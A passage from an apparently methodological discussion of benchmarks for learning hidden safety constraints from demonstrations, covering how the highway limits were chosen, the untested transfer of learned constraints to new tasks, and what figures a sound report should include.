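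Researchers often choose the hidden rule to suit the experiment. Liu and colleagues picked limits that an unconstrained agent would break and an agent given the true cost could obey. This is sensible for a first benchmark, but it leaves out awkward rules. On the highway, they rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, partly because many cars in the recordings were already going faster at the start. They also rejected minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, because the car kept leaving the road to maintain them. The gap they kept is 20 metres, a third of the 60 metres they calculate from the usual two-second advice.

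The most important missing test is whether the learned constraint works on a new task. Neither the main results of this benchmark nor the SafeQIL experiments go beyond step 1, so a constraint that merely describes the demonstrator's habits can score well. Adding step 2 would often take little work. Safety-Gymnasium already has several tasks for the same robots, so a researcher could learn a constraint from one, freeze it and train an agent on another with the same kinds of hazard.

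### What a sound report should state

Readers need to know who or what produced the demonstrations, how many there were, and whether the true cost was used to select them or choose the settings. The report should also state which of the four steps it covers and what stayed frozen.

For each task, a report of the test results should include the number of runs and training seeds, the violation rate with its upper bound, the mean and worst true cost, and the reward or success rate. The same figures for an agent given the true cost, an agent with no constraint and an agent that does nothing would show how hard the task is. If the true region is known, the report should include its overlap with the learned region and whether the errors allow unsafe behavior or forbid safe behavior. For a filter, it should include how often the filter stopped a safe action.
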